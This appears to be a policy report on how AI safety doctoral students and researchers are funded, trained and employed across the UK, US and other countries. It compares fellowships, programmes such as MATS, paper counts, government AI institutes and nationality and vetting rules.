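UKRI shortlisted 32 bids for its second round of AI centres in 2023. King's had proposed STaR-AI (Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI) as a successor to the STAI CDT. UKRI chose 12 centres, and King's is not among the universities named in Research Live's *UKRI invests £117m in AI doctoral training*.

The old centre kept recruiting students, who were to be funded from other sources. For 2024, STAI CDT's *Apply Now* advertised at least four places, and the new students would join the centre's training and events. Earlier intakes averaged about 12 students, based on the total in King's College London's *PhD studentship participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*.

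At least three of those places covered the student's full fees, whether home or international, so students from abroad did not need a separate fee waiver. The centre still kept the 30 per cent limit. EPSRC and the telecoms company BT funded the remaining place, which was open only to home students and came with an extra £2,000 a year.

King's College London now runs STaR-AI as its own doctoral programme. The university says its students' topics range from methods for certifying that an AI system is safe to the effects of AI on work. King's kept its supervisors and training together after losing the bid, but the 2024 advertisement suggests that it could pay for far fewer students.

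### Fellowships from the Future of Life Institute

A student who cannot get a publicly funded place may be able to find a private funder with different rules. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has offered one of the most generous fellowships for safety research, open to applicants of any nationality. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the award covers five years of tuition fees, provides $10,000 for research costs and, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, pays a stipend of $40,000 a year. By comparison, an NSF fellow gets $37,000 a year for three years.

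The fellowship restricts the research topic instead. Fellows must work on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Interpretability research qualifies if it helps researchers judge whether a model could behave catastrophically in new situations. Research that stops autonomous vehicles from colliding does not automatically qualify, and many SAINTS projects would therefore probably fall outside the fellowship's scope.

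FLI also requires fellows to give half their gross pay, including share options, to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The rule applies to companies that are racing to build human-level AI and are not pushing for strong regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It believes that joining such a company does more harm than good, even on a safety team.

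The condition could keep more fellows in universities, nonprofits and government, which need supervisors and independent experts. It could also deter students who want to do interpretability research on a company's own models.

FLI lists 15 technical fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023 and two each from 2024 and 2025. Ten are at American universities and three at British ones. York and Edinburgh can together give UKRI-funded places to about seven international students a year if they fill their intakes. FLI's largest class, in 2022, was about that size, but its fellows were spread across several countries.

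Other donors sometimes pay for a single place. The investment firm Baillie Gifford funded a doctorate on language technology at the University of Edinburgh (2025) that was open to students of any fee status. The funding covered either home fees of about £4,800 a year or overseas fees of £31,500, so an international student would have cost the donor about £107,000 more over four years, excluding fee increases. A university can use gifts like this to take a student whom the UKRI cap or its own waiver budget would exclude, but it must find a donor for each place.

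### What happens when a funder stops

FLI is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening it. Most doctoral programmes admit students once a year, so even a short pause can leave a whole intake without access to this funding. An applicant who finds no funding this winter may take a job and never return to research.

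The pause may matter most for AI governance. NSF has just removed political science, public policy and international relations from its main fellowship. Similar students had another option in the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which paid for research on how the two countries could reduce the risks of competing over AI, but that scheme has paused too. It lists only five fellows, four of them at European universities, so it could never have replaced NSF's support. Still, a student who wants to study an AI treaty has lost two possible funders at almost the same time.

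Private funding can therefore help some people whom public rules exclude, but it has not been large or steady enough to make up for those rules. Public funders can also stop paying, as King's found, but a CDT grant covers several intakes in advance, which gives the university time to look for other money.

### Government grants for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It began with £15 million and grew to £27 million with money from other governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

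The grant programme described in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. About 7 per cent of applications won a grant. The 60 winning projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

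The Alignment Project does not restrict applicants by nationality, but it requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). PhD students can collaborate on a project but cannot lead it unless the university employs them. A doctoral researcher on a Dutch or German employment contract could therefore qualify to lead a project, while a British student on a stipend could not.

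The grants are also a poor fit for a doctorate. AISI recommends that projects last six to 24 months, and it will not pay for training. The money can cover salaries, computing and travel, so a professor could hire an experienced researcher and involve a student whose stipend comes from elsewhere. The student could benefit from computing power that few universities can afford.

At UKRI's minimum rates, £27 million would pay the stipends and home fees of about 250 students for four years. But those students would need supervisors, and AISI's grants pay for people who can start immediately and may later supervise. A country short of senior safety researchers could reasonably fund them first, although some of AISI's grant money goes to researchers abroad.

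This funding has been unreliable too. In February 2026 AISI planned to open a second round that summer, but AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. AISI also launched a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in any country, according to AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

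### Short research programmes

Someone who wants to enter the field quickly can join a short research programme instead. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London. Many mentors work at AI companies, AISI or independent safety organisations.

The table compares a SAINTS doctorate with the MATS programme that starts in January 2027. The extension pay is the rate MATS advertised for its autumn 2026 fellows.

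| | SAINTS doctorate | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of six or 12 months |
| Pay | At least £21,805 a year at the 2026-27 rate | $1,600 a week, then $7,680 a month |
| Other support | Fees and conference costs | Travel, housing and weekday meals |
| Typical intake | About 12 a year | About 120 per cohort |
| Nationality | Any, with limited international places | Any |
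| Visa | Student visa | J-1 visa for Berkeley, no help for London |

MATS pays more than twice as much per week as an NSF fellowship, and one of its cohorts is twice the size of all five SAINTS intakes combined. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026.

Any adult can apply to MATS, whatever their degree, but its visa arrangements limit what it can add to national capacity. It arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas so that foreign fellows can come to Berkeley. Fellows who cannot get one may be able to use the London office, but only if they already have a right to be in Britain. An Indian citizen could therefore get visa help to do safety research in California but not in London.

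A doctorate also gives foreign students better access to the job market afterwards. PhD graduates can apply for a three-year Graduate visa in Britain or for Optional Practical Training (OPT) in the United States. A MATS fellow gets neither and needs employer sponsorship or another visa to stay, so the shorter fellowship route works best for citizens and people who already have permission to work.

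### What former MATS fellows do

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded safety start-ups. Richards reports that in the organisation's survey of its first four programmes, 78 per cent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent independently. Only one was working on making AI more capable.

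The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total, of whom 56 are known to have been working on alignment. If none of the others were, the true share would be 36 per cent. If all of them were, it would be 90 per cent. The figure of 78 per cent is correct only if alumni who did not reply were about as likely to be working on alignment as those who did. Two more alumni who worked on AI capabilities replied after MATS had compiled its statistics, which shows how missing replies can inflate the figure.

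In a later analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part, so it treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect. The programme accepts about one applicant in 18, so it can also choose people who would do well anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate.

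MATS fellows produce research quickly. According to MATS, 75 per cent of the 36 participants in its four-month 2024 extension published a paper, an online post or code. This is a lower standard than a doctoral thesis, but code or a short post can still be useful in a field where people want to test each other's methods straight away.

### Whether safety research needs a doctorate

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, and argues that employers in the field care more about good work than credentials. Even SAINTS tells applicants that many AI careers do not require a PhD.

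These examples show that a doctorate is not essential, but not how often people succeed without one. The two team leaders are exceptional, and someone of average ability may need more training. The MATS results do not show the success rate either, because its fellows come from a wide range of backgrounds and some already have research experience. It would be useful to count how many researchers in each type of job finished a PhD, left one or never started.

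Whether someone needs a doctorate to work in AI safety probably depends on the job. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate is usually the best preparation for leading research, which includes choosing the questions, but accepts that most roles in the field do not require one. An engineer who builds tests for new models can learn much of the work at a company, while someone who wants to run a university group will nearly always need a PhD.

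Limited computing power can also restrict what doctoral students study. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a doctorate, describes often dropping ideas because they seemed to need more computing than the university had. Some safety topics, such as interpretability, are less affected because students can study small models or run experiments on larger ones without training them from scratch. Interpretability therefore suits universities better than research that requires training a frontier model.

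### Starting in 2026 and finishing in 2030

A student who started a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030. If she had instead applied to MATS in August 2026 and won a place, she could have started in January 2027 and completed a 12-month extension by spring 2028. She would then have had more than two years in a safety job by the time her doctorate would have ended.

Critics of the doctorate think this delay is too long for a field that changes quickly. The models a student examines in her first year may be obsolete before she submits her thesis, and a method that worked on them may fail on newer ones. If the most dangerous systems arrive before 2030, new students will graduate too late to help make them safe. American students, who often take five or six years, would graduate even later.

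Doctoral students contribute to research before they graduate. A student who joined the STAI CDT in 2019 had a paper accepted by May 2020. Three FLI fellows from the class of 2022 co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI systems with human feedback, although some of them may have started their doctorates before winning the fellowship. A SAINTS student may take longer to publish because taught courses and teamwork fill much of the first six months.

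The delay therefore matters less for a student who can start research early and change topic as models improve, as an FLI or NSF fellow usually can.

A doctorate also allows someone to train other researchers. One of FLI's 2022 fellows is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and FLI lists 11 safety papers from that researcher's laboratory, but few graduates will advance so quickly. If the student who started in 2026 finished in 2030, spent two years as a postdoc and then found a university post, her first doctoral student would graduate in about 2036.

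## AI safety researchers and institutes by country

New safety graduates need somewhere to work, and most of the field is in a few countries. American and Chinese institutions publish the most AI safety papers, while Britain has the largest government AI safety institute. These comparisons are rough because people disagree about which research counts as safety research.

### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, publishes the most detailed count of safety papers by country. *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024 and credits an article to every country where at least one author works, so international papers count more than once. Highly cited articles are the top 10 per cent of each year's safety articles by citations.

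| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19% |

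American and Chinese authors contributed to at most a third of all safety articles, but to as many as 46 per cent of the highly cited ones. Singapore ranks outside the top ten for total articles, where Japan is tenth with 931, but it has 165 highly cited ones. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of these.

ETO defines AI safety very broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles on safety, security and related concerns, and that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. The count leaves out research that companies and governments keep private. It also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it understates China's output. The German car parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The count therefore probably includes a lot of work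 on reliable vehicles and misses much of what the leading AI companies do.

ETO's estimates also change between updates. ETO previously credited American authors with 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. Its newer figure is lower, even though it covers 2019 to 2024, and 2024 was a much busier year than 2018. American researchers cannot have published fewer articles over the later period, so ETO's data or methods must have changed. Small differences between countries, such as Germany's lead over Britain, therefore mean little.

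*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition. It counts work on risks from frontier models and on misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It puts fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other categories. The paper used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026 by their titles and abstracts, and found 2,328 safety papers, including 657 on interpretability.

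Only 585 of those papers date from 2024 or earlier, while ETO counts about 56,000 articles for the same years, partly because it covers far more journals and conferences. The other three-quarters of the conference papers appeared in 2025 and 2026, after ETO's figures end, so the ETO ranking may already be out of date.

The conference analysis counts papers by organisation, not by country. MATS led 48 of the papers, Mila in Montreal led 46 and Google DeepMind, based in London, led 42. Mila's count is too high because the classifier sometimes credited it with leading papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. The analysis leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

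Of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked, only 150 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth is coming from other researchers, so general machine learning doctorates may contribute more to safety research than the small size of the specialist programmes suggests.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy research. The estimate adds up staff at known safety organisations, so it misses people who split their time between safety and other AI research, as many university professors and their doctoral students probably do.

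If there were about 600 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2025, even a small doctoral programme matters. York and Edinburgh might produce about six graduates a year who specialise in interpretability or frontier models, which would add about 1 per cent to the 2025 total each year.

### Government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these employ some of the safety researchers whom counts based on papers miss. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported about 250 staff in August 2025, including 90 in technical roles. The total may have fallen, or AISI may have changed whom it counts.

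The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center as tiny and without a permanent leader.

| Institute | Staff | Funding | Nationality rule |
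|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 200, over half of them technical | About $80 million a year | Almost any nationality for technical posts |
| US CAISSI | A few small teams | $10 million a year | US citizens only |
| EU AI Office | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | €46.5 million, in a 2025 comparison | EU citizens only |

The British budget is inferred from ABC News' report that CAISSI gets about an eighth as much. The European staff numbers come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so many of its staff do legal and administrative work.

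Much of what these institutes learn stays unpublished. AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in June 2026 to have it resume, according to his office's announcement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

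Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. Canada's institute, announced in November 2024, is part of the industry ministry and evaluates advanced models and develops testing methods, according to the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, found that most institutes prioritize testing models, setting standards and working with other countries. Graduates who want to do basic interpretability research may therefore find few suitable posts there.

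### Five countries compared

The table compares five countries on research output, doctoral funding and employers. The article counts are ETO's, divided by approximate population.

| Country | Safety articles per million people | Highly cited articles per million | Public doctoral funding for international students | Employers for safety graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 4.8 | Closed fellowships, open assistantships | Most of the leading AI companies, many universities |
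| United Kingdom | 36 | 4.5 | Open, usually capped at 30 per cent | Google DeepMind, AISI, universities |
| Canada | 36 | 5.0 | Limited share of scholarships, open assistantships | Mila and other university groups, a government institute |
| Singapore | At most 155 | 27 | A dedicated international award | Universities, a government-backed institute |
| China | 5 | 0.6 | Main award for study abroad is for Chinese citizens | Large technology companies, universities |

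The United States, Britain and Canada publish almost the same number of safety articles per person, although their funding rules differ. China has the second-largest total even though most of its doctoral students are Chinese, so a large country can produce a lot of safety research without recruiting many students from abroad. Singapore has by far the most highly cited articles per person, and it pays for foreign doctoral students. But it also recruits established professors from abroad, and it is a single rich city, so comparing it with national averages is misleading.

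Comparing five countries cannot establish whether open funding causes more safety research. The countries differ in wealth, language, salaries, computing power and the age of their AI industries, and any of these could explain the results. Causation could also run the other way, because a country where most graduates stay to work risks less by funding foreigners. In addition, the period ETO covers ends before the first students on four-year awards under UKRI's 2021 rules finished in 2025.

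Countries differ more in their AI employers than in their research output. American AI companies raised $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, compared with $13.9 billion in China and $13.8 billion in Britain, according to OECD figures reported by 150sec. Venture capital is a poor measure of safety jobs because most of the money goes to other work, but it indicates where an AI graduate will get the most offers. The National's *Three zones of AI global success and the different tale each tells* (2025) reports that the Global AI Index found Britain good at training AI talent but poor at turning it into lasting companies and careers. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) identifies access to capital as a barrier for Britain.

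Government jobs only partly make up for this. AISI pays most staff up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times. An institute that relies on people who forgo much higher pay may lose them after a few years.

### Jobs that depend on citizenship or clearance

Some safety jobs have their own nationality rules, which apply years after the funding decision. A country can therefore pay for an international student's doctorate and then be unable to employ the graduate in its own AI safety institute.

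A Brazilian student who starts a doctorate in interpretability at York in 2027 and finishes in 2031 could, under current rules, apply for most technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Careers*, it can hire almost all nationalities for these jobs and sponsor their visas. In 2026 it advertised research posts on using interpretability and other methods to detect misalignment that does not show in a model's behaviour. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, AISI accepted applicants of any nationality, required a basic background check and strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter Terrorist Check.

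That check, and the more thorough Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The student would have lived there for four. Developed Vetting, the check for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten years, so she might have to wait until 2037. The ten-year requirement would also rule her out of some research outside AISI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Scientist*, an advert for a post in applied mathematics, requires eligibility for Developed Vetting.

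A foreign graduate with a thesis on AI governance would find Britain's AISI harder to join than one with a technical thesis, because its non-technical roles follow the civil service's nationality rules. These rules allow applications from Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain and a few other groups. An Indian or Canadian graduate with permission to work could apply, but a Brazilian, Chinese or American graduate would generally need indefinite leave to remain first.

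In the United States, all jobs at CAISSI require citizenship, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so even green card holders are ineligible. The rule excludes the international students who make up about 60 per cent of each new class of American computer science PhDs, and becoming a citizen can take well over a decade.

It is unclear how much the citizenship rule limits CAISSI in practice. In 2026 it advertised a technical post under a fast hiring procedure for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", according to CAISI, but that is the procedure's standard justification and applies to many technical jobs. By the end of September none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, so its small budget may limit it more than the citizenship rule does.

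The EU AI Office is better evidence that a nationality rule can hurt recruitment. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. The office also pays much less than AI companies and takes months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Transformer suggests that AISI's openness to foreigners may be one reason it grew faster, but AISI also had more money and more freedom over pay.

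### The security case

Government testers learn things that would help an attacker. At AISI, they try to make models explain how to produce biological weapons or break into computer networks, and find out which attempts work. AISI also tested Anthropic's Mythos model while Anthropic was withholding it from the public for fear of misuse. A hostile government could gain a great deal by placing one person on such a team, or by threatening the family of someone already there. Security officials find it harder to check the past of an applicant who has lived mostly abroad, which is why vetting depends on residence as well as nationality.

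CAISSI has further reasons for caution because, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it looks for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' models and works with the intelligence agencies. But NIST describes the national security evaluations that CAISSI leads as unclassified, so secrecy alone does not explain why every CAISSI job requires citizenship. Most US civil service jobs require citizenship, whatever the subject.

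Citizenship is a crude test of whether someone can be trusted. It excludes a Canadian who has worked in the United States for ten years, and a citizen still needs vetting for sensitive work. AISI matches its vetting to the post, which lets it hire more widely. For example, an American, Xander Davies, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. But AISI then has to control who sees what, and a mistake could expose dangerous information.

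American agencies disagree about how far to limit research ties with China. AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026) reports that NSF plans to stop funding collaborations with organisations on government risk lists, including some Chinese universities. Officials from the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health told Congress they were reviewing similar policies but currently assess risk case by case. Senior Republicans want one strict rule for every agency.

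A sudden change in such rules can also interrupt a doctorate. In February 2026, supervisors at NIST told foreign researchers that they could stay for only three years, including time already spent there, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Two partner universities had 33 international students doing research at NIST, and many doctorates there take five years or more. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) argued that the limit would make it harder for companies to work with NIST in fields that rely on foreign talent.

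NIST said it wanted to reduce risks to the country. In March its acting director wrote that there was no time limit, but Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that managers had not restored the agreements they had already shortened and that some researchers were leaving anyway. Most of the affected students worked in physics rather than AI. Still, an international safety student choosing between projects at a government laboratory and a university would now have good reason to choose the university.

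### Countries that send students abroad

A country with very few AI safety researchers may have nobody to supervise a doctorate in the field, so it has to send students abroad and risks losing them. If it sent 20 students to the United States and they stayed at the same rate as South Korean graduates, 11 would have left the United States ten years after finishing. At the Iranian rate, only one would have left. Graduates who leave do not necessarily return home.

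Even rich countries lose people this way. Pal told Transformer that European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. At least two EU AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025. Losing two people matters much less in Europe, which has many other AI researchers, than it would in a country with only five.

There is less evidence that emigration helps the country of origin. India's yearly output of safety articles grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, although most Indians with American doctorates stay in the United States. Emigration did not prevent this growth, and emigrants may have contributed to it by writing articles with colleagues in India, which ETO credits to both countries. India's large universities and the worldwide boom in AI could explain the growth equally well. Only 4 per cent of the articles are highly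 cited, and many may have little to do with advanced AI because the definition of safety is broad.

ETO also tracks collaboration between countries, so researchers could test the idea. They would need to count the Indian safety articles with co-authors in the United States and check how many of those co-authors had studied in India. Tracking these co-authors over time would show whether joint work continues after an emigrant's old colleagues and supervisors have left their institutions.

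Returning graduates should help more directly, because they can teach students and advise their government. But a graduate who returns to a country with no safety group may have to take an ordinary software job. A duty to return like China's works best in a country with universities and companies that can use graduates' skills. A smaller country could instead promise a research post before the student leaves.

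Citizenship rules abroad may bring some graduates home. An Indian citizen who finishes a safety doctorate in California cannot work for CAISI, but India has its own institute, which can hire Indian citizens without sponsoring a visa. It would probably pay far less than an American company, so the job is most likely to attract graduates who want to work in government or already want to return.
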